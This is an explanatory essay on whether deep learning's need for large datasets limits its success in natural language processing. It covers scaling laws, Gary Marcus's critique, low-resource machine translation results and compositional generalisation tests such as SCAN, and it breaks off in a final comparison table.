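# Does deep learning's need for very large datasets limit its record in natural language processing?

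## What it means to say deep learning needs too much data

Deep learning trains computers by example instead of by rule. Engineers build a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple arithmetic units, and adjust the numbers inside it until it turns the inputs they have into the outputs they want. Deep learning now dominates natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, including translation, question answering, dictation and conversation. Its networks learn from trillions of words, while a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that, and critics have long argued that the difference shows a weakness in the method. Gary Marcus made the best-known version of this argument in *Deep Learning* (2018), where the first of the ten problems he listed was that the method was "data hungry".

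Whether that is a criticism depends on what the systems need the data for, and on what happens when they do not get it.

### How a network learns from text

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the network receives the words "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. In a toy version with a vocabulary of four words, it assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

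Suppose the sentence in the training text continues with "all". The training program scores the prediction with a number called the loss, where lower is better. *Large Language Models*, an earlier draft chapter of the same textbook, defines the loss for a single word as the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that came next. With natural logarithms, the probability of 0.44 for "all" gives a loss of 0.82. If the sentence had continued with "that", the loss would have been 2.53, and a network that gave the right word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The program averages the losses over a batch of text, works backwards through the layers to find which way each internal number should move to reduce the average, and shifts all of them slightly. After that, "all" is a little more probable in this position. The text doesn't need to be labelled by people,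 because the next word is the answer.

Predicting text from a large part of the web teaches a network much more than word order, because grammar and facts also help with prediction. For example, a network completing "The square root of 4 is" does better if it has learned some arithmetic.

Training data is measured in tokens, and the size of a model in parameters. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads, each a word or part of a word. English tokens are mostly whole words, but text in other languages is often split into smaller pieces, and Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German sentence of 12 words. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

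A language model uses data at three stages, and the amount needed differs at each. Pretraining, the next-word prediction on general text just described, comes first and uses the most. Fine-tuning trains the same network further on a smaller set of examples. For fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, Jurafsky and Martin put the usual number in the tens or hundreds of thousands. A single narrow task can take far fewer. In the experiments in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), performance on many tasks had levelled off by 5,000 examples. In-context learning needs only instructions or a few worked examples, which a user puts in the prompt. The model then does the new task straight away, but its parameters don't change, so it keeps nothing it picked up once the conversation ends.

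A system may need five thousand examples of a new task, or three, or none, and still depend on pretraining on trillions of tokens of text. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) describes pretraining and fine-tuning as a coupled system, in which the results of pretraining strongly affect how efficient fine-tuning can be. Deep learning appears to need little data if we count only the fine-tuning examples, but a great deal if we include the pretraining text.

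### Sample efficiency depends on the score

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. The level has to be part of the statement. Here are two invented learners, with their scores out of 100 on the same language test after different amounts of training:

| Training text | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 60 | 45 |
| 10 million tokens | 70 | 60 |
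| 100 million tokens | 74 | 80 |
| 1 billion tokens | 75 | 90 |

Which of two learners uses data more efficiently can depend on the target score. Suppose learner A needs a million tokens to reach a score of 60 and learner B needs ten million, so A is ten times as efficient at that score. B reaches 80 with 100 million tokens, but A still hasn't reached it after a billion and has almost stopped improving.

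Crossings like this happen with real learners too. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, reports a comparison in which the curves crossed in 15 of 36 cases, though it also cites papers suggesting that curves do not cross. *LCDB 1.1* (2025) tested how crossings affect a selection procedure that starts many learners on a little data, discards the weak ones and gives the rest more. The procedure almost always ended with the best or second-best learner when curves seldom crossed, but did so less reliably when they often crossed, since the learner that would eventually do best can perform poorly on little data.

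A learner that does better with little data often has a strong inductive bias, meaning that it prefers some generalisations over others before seeing any data. This bias greatly reduces the data needed if it suits the task, but a poorly suited bias can limit performance however much data follows. Children presumably bring a good deal of bias to language, though linguists have long disputed how much of it is specific to language. Whether children or machines do better may depend on whether the test is of a four-year-old's grammar or of translation among a hundred languages.

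### The scaling law

Loss falls with more text regularly enough for a formula to describe it. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law. The one in widest use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 language models at DeepMind, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final loss L to

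L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. Someone with perfect English still couldn't be sure what follows "So long and thanks for". A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, N, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, D. A and B set how large these two losses are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. B/D^β is the closest thing the field has to a measure of deep learning's need for data.

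The constants have needed correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published graph and found that the original fit did not match them well. The fitting program had stopped too early, as the original team later confirmed, and rounding β to two decimals in the paper had worsened the mismatch.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
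|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Even the corrected B is loose, with a standard error of about 1,293.

The formula's shape is also a problem, because adding the two shortfalls together implies that extra text helps a small network as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on two large sets of training runs and found that it does not. The formula is accurate in the middle of the range but is off by several percent when the network is very large for its text, or the text very large for its network. Raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power removed most of the error. For the largest runs, well outside the range used for fitting, the average error fell from 5.17 to 0.70 percent on one set but barely changed on the other. Besiroglu and colleagues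 had already noticed that the formula fitted badly only for five runs with extremely little text per parameter. The formula needs the most caution for large networks with little text, which is the case that critics of data hunger care about.

It also predicts only loss, and a given fall in loss does not produce a fixed gain on any particular task. It assumes that training makes at most one full pass over the text (one epoch), so repeated passes need separate treatment.

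Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the large language models of the time were trained on too little data for their size. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each was trained on 300 billion tokens. Using the same amount of computing as Gopher, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed both models on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it averaged 67.5 percent, over 7 points higher than Gopher.

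### What Marcus argued, and what systems could do in 2018

Four years earlier, Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, had compared deep learning with the way people learn. A person told once that a *schmister* is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 can immediately say whether they have any schmisters, and whether their best friend does. In an experiment Marcus ran in 1999, seven-month-old infants picked up abstract, language-like rules from two minutes of unlabelled examples. Deep learning, Marcus wrote, had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, and worked best with "thousands, millions or even billions of training examples".

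This view drew on an experiment from 1997, in which he trained small networks to copy a number from input to output. He wrote the numbers in binary and used only even ones for training. The networks copied the even numbers from training and some new even numbers, but they failed on all the odd ones, giving 14 for 15, for instance. Adding units or layers did not help. He concluded that networks in general can generalize between their training examples but fail outside them. He regarded data hunger, along with several of his other nine problems, as an extension of that fault.

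He could cite the language systems of the day as evidence. Speech recognition and translation had improved greatly, but no deep learning system could draw open-ended inferences from a text with anything like human accuracy. Systems did well on SQuAD, a benchmark in which they mark the words in a passage that answer a question. But when Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to each passage, average accuracy across sixteen models dropped from 75 to 36 percent. Chatbots had disappointed, and Facebook had cut M, its general-purpose assistant, back to a few chores such as calendar entries.

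Other researchers quickly objected, and Synced's *Gary Marcus Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) collected some of their replies. Tom Dietterich answered that neural translation worked better than anything the older, rule-based tradition of AI had produced. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to return to rules, but it leaves open how much data the translation systems needed. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which needs a human label on every example.

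Pretraining on raw text has since supported LeCun's objection by removing the need for most labels. Marcus had already considered systems that learn by predicting the next frame of a video, which is the same idea as predicting the next word, and judged that they would still need a lot of data and still lack explicit variables. He was right about the quantity of data, which grew to trillions of tokens of text.

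### Three claims under one name

"Data hungry" runs together three claims, and each could be true with the others false.

The mildest version of the claim is that deep learning fails where data are scarce. Marcus wrote that it is often not an ideal solution when data are limited. The obvious tests are low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on, and translation between languages with little parallel text (sentences paired with their translations). A low score on these tests is weak evidence by itself, because every method does worse with less data. The useful comparison is with other methods given the same data.

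Another claim is that deep learning needs more data than people do to learn the same skill. In total word counts, this is not in doubt. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates that a child has met between 100 million and 1 billion words by the age of 13. But this is a claim about what training requires. Needing ten thousand times as much English as a child does not make a model worse at English, provided that the text exists and somebody can pay for the computing. The need for extra data limits performance only where the text runs out.

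The most serious claim is that more data of the same kind would not fix the failures. A million more even numbers would not have helped the networks of 1997. This claim is hard to reconcile with the complaint about scarce data. If a failure disappears when the training text grows, the problem was a shortage of text, and Marcus's deeper diagnosis was wrong for that case. If the failure persists, "data hungry" is the wrong name for it, because more text does not help. The claim also depends heavily on the words "of the same kind", since odd numbers in the training set would have been data of another kind, and a change to the network is not data at all. Marcus himself accepted that convolution, which wires a network to treat a shape the same way wherever it appears in an image, fully solves one problem in this family.

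### Language systems in late 2026

Deep learning's record in natural language processing has changed a great deal. Jurafsky and Martin write that machine translation is now sometimes as good as the work of professional translators or better, and that language models have "completely revolutionized" programming. They also had a model, Claude Opus 5, check the first eight chapters of their textbook for mistakes, and they report that it "found a lot."

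The schmister example is no longer a useful test of what these systems can do. A user can type the definition into a prompt and ask who qualifies, which is in-context learning at its simplest. The example now bears only on how much data the systems need, because they learned to use a definition on sight through pretraining on trillions of tokens, more than any child needs.

Some of the remaining weaknesses have no evident connection with the amount of text. For example, language models seldom generate questions to clarify what a user meant, and respond based on wrong assumptions instead. Limited language coverage does seem connected with the amount of text. Google trained Gemini on 140 languages and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 119 languages and dialects, out of about 7,000 languages in the world.

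## Machine translation between languages with little parallel text

Most languages have little text, and even less that comes with a translation, so deep learning's need for data should be a particular problem in translation. Translation also allows a fair comparison between deep learning and an older kind of system, because researchers could train both on the same sentences.

Phrase-based statistical translation, the older kind, works from counts. A program matches the words of each training sentence with those of its translation and builds a large table of short phrases, each with its possible translations and their probabilities. To translate a new sentence, the program splits it into phrases from the table, tries many combinations and orders of their translations, and keeps the one with the highest total score. Part of that score comes from a simple language model, which rates how common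 each short run of words is in the target language. If a word isn't in the table, the program usually copies it unchanged.

Neural translation replaces the table with a network. Its encoder turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and its decoder predicts the translation one token at a time from those numbers and the tokens it has already produced. The network is trained like a language model, with the human translation as the correct output. It has a much weaker inductive bias than a phrase-based system, which is built on the assumption that short phrases have reusable translations. The network has to learn even that from its examples.

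Researchers usually score both with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely a machine's output matches a human reference translation. Suppose the reference is "the police asked the protesters to move back" and the machine produces "the police told the protesters to move back". Seven of its eight words match the reference, as do five of its seven two-word runs, three of its six three-word runs and two of its five four-word runs. BLEU is the geometric mean of these four fractions, scaled to 100 and reduced if the output is shorter than the reference. The score here is 59. If the machine had kept "asked" but ended with "move forward", it would have scored 84 despite reversing the meaning. Such scoring errors partly cancel out over thousands of sentences, but scores from different test sets or target languages are not comparable.

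### The learning curves of 2017

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained neural and phrase-based systems to translate English into Spanish, doubling the parallel text ten times from 0.4 million to 385.7 million English words. With the least text, the neural system scored 1.6 and the phrase-based system 16.4. At 24.1 million words the neural system led by 25.7 to 24.7, and with all the text it led by 31.1 to 28.4. It also beat a phrase-based system with an extra language model built from 2 billion words, which scored 30.4.

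The curves cross between 12 and 24 million words, and the graph's caption gives about 15 million. Later writers sometimes cite a crossover above 100 million words, presumably from the comparison with the stronger phrase-based system.

When trained on little parallel text, the neural system produced fluent Spanish unrelated to the English source. After training on 0.4 million words, it translated the first test sentence, "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama", as the Spanish for "a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination". At 6 million words it had most of the sentence right but called the strategy Syrian instead of Republican, and at 12 million the translation was correct. A reader who knew no English could not have told that the first version was wrong, whereas phrase-based systems tend to leave words untranslated when they fail.

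Neural systems needed more text overall, but they could still be better at translating words they had never seen. Koehn and Knowles also compared two German-to-English systems that had the same BLEU score. The neural system correctly translated 60.1 percent of the words that had never occurred in training, and the phrase-based system 53.2 percent, partly because the neural system could build a translation from fragments of a word.

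### How much of the problem was tuning

Koehn and Knowles had used settings that suit large datasets. Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, tried settings meant for small ones. They took 159,000 sentence pairs from German and English TED talks, about 3.2 million English words, and halved the set repeatedly until 5,000 pairs (100,000 words) remained. Then they changed the neural system step by step, without giving it more text.

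| German to English, trained on 100,000 words | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Neural system with the earlier settings | 0.0 |
| With standard improvements to the network and its training | 7.2 |
| With the vocabulary cut from 14,000 to 2,000 word pieces | 12.1 |
| With smaller batches of text at each training step | 12.4 |
| With heavier dropout, including whole words | 15.9 |
| With the learning rate, depth and other settings tuned | 16.6 |
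| Phrase-based system | 15.9 |

The smaller vocabulary helped because a network cannot learn much about a word piece that appears only two or three times in the training data. Cutting rare words into shorter pieces makes each piece more frequent. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network or deletes input words during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorise the few sentences it has.

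On the full 3.2 million words, the same settings raised the neural score from 25.7 to 32.8, compared with 26.6 for the phrase-based system. The tuned network scored higher than the phrase-based system at every data size tested. On about 90,000 Korean–English sentence pairs, the tuned network scored 10.4, compared with 2.9 for the untuned network and 6.6 for the phrase-based system.

Neural translation's collapse on small datasets therefore came largely from settings that nobody had adapted to them, and the claim that it needs tens of millions of words to compete was wrong. The amount of text still mattered a great deal. The tuned system's score roughly doubled with 32 times as much text, and its lead over the phrase-based system at 100,000 words was less than one point. Sennrich and Zhang also gave neither system extra text in the target language alone, which phrase-based systems can easily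 use.

### Back-translation and multilingual training

Text in a single language is far more plentiful than parallel text. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, found a way to train a neural translator on it, called back-translation. To build a system that translates Turkish into English, an engineer would:

1. Train a system in the opposite direction, from English to Turkish, on whatever parallel text exists.
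2. Collect ordinary English text.
3. Translate it into Turkish with the first system.
4. Pair each machine-made Turkish sentence with its English original.
5. Train the Turkish-to-English system on the real and machine-made pairs together.

The Turkish half of the new pairs contains mistakes, but the English half is genuine, and the final system has to produce English. The method added 2.1 to 3.4 BLEU points for Turkish to English, and 2.8 to 3.7 between English and German. Burlot and Yvon (2019), in *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation*, confirmed that it was very effective but thought it still did not take full advantage of the single-language text available.

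Back-translation helps less in the other direction. Using it to train a system that translates into Turkish requires genuine Turkish text, and many languages have too little text online for this method. The system that produces the back-translations must also be good enough for its output to be worth learning from.

In multilingual training, engineers instead train one network on parallel text for many languages at once and mark each example with the target language. The languages share most of the parameters and many of the tokens, so what the network learns from a language with ample text carries over to its relatives. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, found good translation for some languages with fewer than 1,000 sentence pairs. They noted that many of these seemed to be close relatives of languages with plenty of text. The drawback is that the languages also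 share the network's limited capacity, and quality used to fall as developers added more of them.

Meta's project *No Language Left Behind* (2022) extended multilingual training to more than 200 languages. The team paid for human translations in 43 languages as a starting point. It then built software to find sentences with the same meaning in different languages, which yielded hundreds of millions of new sentence pairs for low-resource languages. It also changed the training to reduce memorisation, and released Flores-200, a test set with professional translations of the same sentences in every language.

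In tests by Alastruey and colleagues, a version of the resulting system with about 3 billion parameters did better than Meta's later general-purpose model Llama 3, with 70 billion, on languages with little parallel text. They measured quality with chrF++, which resembles BLEU but mainly compares runs of letters. For translation from English into languages with fewer than 40,000 sentence pairs, the older system scored 32.5 and Llama 3 scored 26.3. For languages with over 50 million pairs, the two scored almost the same.

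### Quality by amount of text in 2026

Omnilingual MT is Meta's successor to that project and covers about 1,600 languages. The team trained Llama 3 models further on text in over 2,000 languages, including Bible translations, dictionaries and 135 million back-translated sentences. The table gives chrF++ scores for translation out of English on a newer test set, with languages grouped by the number of sentence pairs available.

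| System | Over 50 million | 1 to 50 million | 40,000 to 1 million | 1,000 to 40,000 | Under 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilingual MT, 8 billion parameters | 60.7 | 45.8 | 30.8 | 18.8 | 12.6 |
| No Language Left Behind, 3 billion | 62.9 | 46.8 | 24.6 | 17.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 63.6 | 43.7 | 26.0 | 16.0 | 13.4 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 62.6 | 40.9 | 24.0 | 14.8 | 11.6 |

GPT-OSS and Gemma 3 are general-purpose open models from OpenAI and Google. Each column averages over different languages, so comparisons are safer down a column than along a row, but the fall from left to right is too large and regular for the choice of languages to explain. Meta's new system has its clearest lead between 40,000 and a million pairs. Below 1,000 pairs, training specifically for translation brought no advantage.

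Human ratings show a larger improvement. Bilingual raters scored translations in 57 language directions from 1 to 5. Omnilingual MT averaged 2.99 when translating from languages with at least a million sentence pairs into languages with fewer, compared with 1.61 for the strongest competing systems. Between well-resourced languages, the averages were 4.03 and 3.45.

These systems translate from low-resource languages better than into them. Alastruey and colleagues kept the Gospel of John out of training, translated it between English and 1,560 languages, and estimated human ratings from an automatic measure. When translating into English, Omnilingual MT conveyed the core meaning most of the time for 440 languages, about twice as many as No Language Left Behind. Only about 130 languages reached a good standard with either system. When translating from English, competing systems were close to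 random beyond 300 or 400 languages, and Omnilingual MT was close to random beyond about 1,200.

The strongest commercial models do better than the open ones, at least in one test. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) had each model translate English passages through a chain of four languages and back into English, and used another model to check what survived. Gemini 3 Flash returned 97 percent of passages in acceptable condition on chains of well-resourced languages, 78.5 percent on a chain through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and 40 percent on one through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. The next-best model, Gemma 4, scored 60 and 4 percent on the last two chains, and many others were near zero on both. Errors accumulate along a chain, so single translations would look better. Still, developers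 can all collect text from the same public web, so unless Google has a large private supply of Quechua and Guarani, most models are learning less from the existing text than they could.

The label "low-resource" covers very different cases. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) tested several large models on two West African languages in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*. Human raters scored translations into Hausa between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5, but translations into Fongbe only between 1.0 and 2.2.

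*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) is more optimistic. Across eight languages, it found that four leading models preserved the meaning of medical texts as well in low-resource languages as in others. BLEU scores varied from 15.5 to 54.3, but an automatic measure of similarity in meaning stayed between 0.937 and 0.976 out of 1. Such measures can be unreliable for low-resource languages. Adjovi and colleagues found that a related measure gave similarities above 0.99 between sentences in Hausa and between sentences in Fongbe, so it could do little to distinguish good translations from bad. The medical study used a different measure, so this problem may not fully apply to it.

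Models' grammatical accuracy varies across languages in the same way as their translation quality. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested six families of open models on 121,305 minimal pairs in 101 languages. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one feature, such as "many details remain" and "many details remains", and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50 percent. The table shows averages for the largest model in each family, before and after the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

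| Text in Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web | Languages | After pretraining | As an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion tokens | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% |
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% |

The test covers only agreement between subjects and verbs or participles, and the web counts are a proxy for training data that the developers have not released. Scores varied widely among languages in the lowest group, which includes some extinct languages, such as Gothic, that will never have much more text.

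Some of the models' grammatical weakness in that group came from how they were tested. Accuracy rose when Chen and Jumelet put a short statement in the same language before each sentence, such as the equivalent of "this is a sentence in German". The gain was largest for languages with little text.

### Why a gap remains

Poor test sets may exaggerate the gap. Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, asked one native speaker of each of four languages to check 50 reference translations from FLORES+, the current version of Meta's test set. The speakers accepted 34 of the Japanese translations, 27 of the Asante Twi, 12 of the South Azerbaijani and only 1 of the Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. One English sentence described police asking protesters to move back onto the pavement. The Jinghpaw reference, translated back into English, included the words "they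 informed them to organize the houses that blocked the way". A system that translated the sentence correctly would lose points for not matching this reference.

Other sentences had no natural translation. The region's climate does not have four seasons, and Jinghpaw has no native word for spring. When Taguchi and colleagues trained translation systems on good, natural Jinghpaw, the systems did badly on FLORES+ but much better on a test set the team wrote. Bad reference translations therefore partly explain the low scores for some languages. They can't explain most of the gap, because scores also drop steeply on the round-trip test, which uses no references, and human raters saw competing systems fail when translating into low-resource languages.

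The effect of tokenisation is harder to separate from that of the amount of text. Developers usually build a model's token vocabulary from the text they have, so a language with little text gets few tokens of its own and its words break into small fragments. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, measured what share of a model's tokens appears when it reads 3,000 sentences in a given language. For Arabic in one Qwen3 model, the share was 1.6 percent, or 2,469 of 151,669 tokens. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had especially low shares in nearly all the models. The share's correlation with translation quality ranged from 0.47 to 0.72 for all but one of the models tested.

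That correlation does not show that tokens are the cause, since a shortage of text would produce both few tokens and poor translation. Sennrich and Zhang have better evidence, because they gained 4.9 points by changing the vocabulary while keeping the text the same. Differences between languages also matter. Qian and Scherrer found that the models translated worse from Chinese into French than from French into Italian, although all three languages have plenty of text.

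Much of the text that does exist is too narrow in subject or style. The Bible is one of the main sources of parallel text for Omnilingual MT because it is available in so many languages, but it covers few subjects and its language is often old and formal. Koehn and Knowles had already shown in their 2017 experiments how badly a neural system can translate outside the subject it was trained on. One system they trained on software text translated the German for "Look around you" as "Switches to paused". Alastruey and colleagues also found a few languages that had over a million sentence pairs but were still translated poorly. They suspected that the text was very bad or narrow in some cases, and that in others the tokens were poorly suited to a rare script.

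The evidence most strongly supports the amount of text as the main cause. Translation quality in Alastruey and colleagues' system improved noticeably at around 40,000 sentence pairs, slightly more than a Bible provides, and again at around a million. Adding text also improved translation in Llama 3.1. On 20 of the hardest languages, the ordinary model with 8 billion parameters scored 9.4 for translation out of English, and 24.1 after Meta's multilingual training. Some of that gain came from a larger vocabulary with more tokens for neglected scripts. Still, the improvement is hard to reconcile with the strong form of Marcus's argument, in which more data of the same kind would not help.

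The models also fail to make full use of the text they have. For the same 20 languages, Meta's team searched the existing parallel text for sentences similar to the one being translated and put them in the prompt. This raised the score for translation into English from 29.9 to 36.2. Fine-tuning the model on the same parallel text, without adding examples to the prompt, lowered the score slightly to 29.0, perhaps because the same English sentences recurred so often. But when the fine-tuned model also got the examples in its prompt, it scored 36.7, although it had already trained on them. Researchers have also tried translating from material in the prompt with Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, using a single grammar book.

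## Combining known words in new ways: the SCAN commands

More text improved translation for most languages, but Marcus's deeper complaint was about failures that more text of the same kind would not fix. His 1997 networks, for example, copied even numbers but not odd ones. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) looked for a similar failure in recurrent networks, which dominated translation at the time. These networks read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. Lake and Baroni tested whether they could combine known words in new ways, as people do. A person who learns a new verb, "to dax", can immediately follow the instructions "dax twice" and "sing and dax". Researchers call this ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts compositional generalisation.

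### What the networks had to do

Lake and Baroni's test, SCAN, is a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with the sequence of actions that carries it out. It has 13 words and six actions: walk, run, look, jump, turn left and turn right. The words combine by fixed rules. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat the phrase before them. For example, "jump opposite left" means turn left twice and then jump, and "jump around left" means turn left and jump, four times.

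In the "jump" test, the training data includes "jump" only by itself, paired with the action JUMP, but includes the other verbs in every kind of command. The network is then tested on commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice". The correct output is LTURN LTURN JUMP for the first half, followed by WALK WALK WALK for the second. The training data includes "walk opposite left", so to get the first half right, the network only needs to replace WALK with JUMP in the actions for that command.

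Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs on each of four tests.

| Test | Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | Those that need up to 22 actions | Those that need 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and commands without it | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
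| "Jump" | "Jump" alone, and commands without it | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

A shortage of examples does not explain the score on "jump". On random splits of the commands, a network trained on only 4 percent of them, about 840, reached roughly 93 percent accuracy. In the "jump" test, the training data included thousands of commands showing how "twice", "opposite" and "and" work, and training repeated "jump" itself about 10,000 times. The networks did far better with "turn left" because the left-turn action also occurs, in many positions, in the answers to commands such as "walk left".

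A few combined commands with "jump" helped more than all that repetition. When Lake and Baroni added 8 of them to the training set, accuracy on the others rose to 38.3 percent. With 16 it was 77.8 percent, and with 32 it was 88.4 percent. The networks could learn to use the verb, but only after seeing it used in many ways.

A small translation experiment had the same result. Lake and Baroni trained a network on 10,000 short English–French sentence pairs plus a thousand copies of "I am daxy" with its translation. The network correctly translated only one of eight new sentences with "daxy", such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy". It translated all eight correctly when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions during training.

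The length test is harder to interpret. "Walk around left thrice" takes 24 actions, so no command of that form fits within the 22-action limit for training. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that about 80 percent of the test commands contain this pattern. Low scores may reflect the unfamiliar combination as well as the length of the answer. Length does matter, though. When Lake and Baroni told their best network how many actions to produce, its accuracy rose to 60.2 percent, but it still did much worse on the longest sequences.

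### People learning an invented language

English speakers already know that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk", but a network trained from scratch has little evidence of this, as Lake and Baroni acknowledged. In *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019) therefore gave people a language of seven made-up words that stood for sequences of coloured circles. In one version, "dax" meant a red circle, "wif" meant a green one, and "fep" tripled the colour before it, so "dax fep" meant three red circles. "Wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green, and "kiki" swapped the order of the phrases on either side of it.

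Participants saw 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then had to work out new instructions. One colour word appeared only by itself in the examples but was part of every test instruction, like "jump" in SCAN. People got 84.3 percent right when an instruction used one of the three function words, and 76.0 percent when it combined them. On instructions longer than any they had studied, they got 72.5 percent. These figures exclude participants who failed attention checks or did not complete the study phase. With everyone included, the score on instructions with one function word was 72.0 percent. Recurrent networks trained on the same 14 examples, about 700 times each, never exceeded 2.5 percent.

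People tended to bring three assumptions to the task: that different words have different meanings, that each word stands for one circle, and that the circles follow the order of the words. The last two were wrong for this language and caused many of their mistakes. Adults may have been born with such preferences or learned them over decades of using language, whereas the networks had no earlier experience. The experiment is good evidence that 14 examples are enough for a learner with suitable inductive biases, but it doesn't show how a network could acquire them.

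### Adding variety to the training data

The simplest remedy is data augmentation, in which a program makes new training examples out of old ones. It might, for instance, invent a verb "walk2" that is used exactly like "walk" but has its own action. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) review several such methods and report that earlier researchers brought transformers, the design behind today's language models, close to perfect accuracy on "jump" by adding verbs. They also warn that some methods re-create the test commands and add them to the training set, so the network no longer has to generalise.

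Moisio and colleagues avoided that problem in their own experiments. They added nonsense verbs to SCAN, kept "jump" out of every combined command, and held the total amount of training text roughly constant. Accuracy on "jump" rose from 3 percent with ten extra verbs to 93 percent with 90. Presumably a network can separately memorise what each of three or four verbs does, but with nearly a hundred it does better to learn one rule for all of them.

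### Breaking a command into parts

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced least-to-most prompting, which needs no training on SCAN. The method uses a large pretrained model and two prompts, one with eight examples of splitting a long command into shorter ones and one with 14 examples of turning commands into actions. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model first lists "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translates them in turn, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next.

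According to *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025), this method scored 99.7 percent on SCAN, compared with 16 percent for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The 2017 networks had trained on more than 16,000 commands.

The model had help from its earlier training on a huge amount of text and from people who knew SCAN's rules, whose prompts showed it how to take commands apart. It also wrote its answers in a shorthand based on the programming language Python, which a separate script expanded into the full list of actions, so the model didn't have to write out long repetitions correctly. But the prompts didn't add to its training data, so the model already had the necessary skills, which ordinary prompting had failed to bring out.

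### Practising on thousands of small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, returned to the problem with a different kind of training. Meta-learning trains a network on many small learning tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. Their version, meta-learning for compositionality, works like this:

1. A program invents a small language by assigning colours to some made-up words and random rules to others.
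2. It writes 14 study examples in that language and 10 new instructions.
3. The network receives the study examples together with one of the new instructions and predicts the answer.
4. The training program compares the prediction with the target answer and adjusts the parameters, as in ordinary training.
5. The process repeats with other languages, 100,000 in all, so that memorising any one of them is of little use.
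6. For the test, the parameters stay fixed and the network gets examples from a language it has not met.

The network was an ordinary transformer with only 1.4 million parameters. In its most systematic run, it answered every instruction from the human experiment correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When it chose answers at random according to their probabilities, it got 82.4 percent right, compared with 80.7 percent for people. It also made some human-like mistakes, though Lake and Baroni had mixed such mistakes into its training.

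For SCAN, they shuffled the meanings of the words from one episode to the next, so the network had to rely on the study examples. They also tried COGS, a test of converting English sentences into logical formulas. The table compares the method with ordinary training of the same kind of network.

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.9% | 99.96% |
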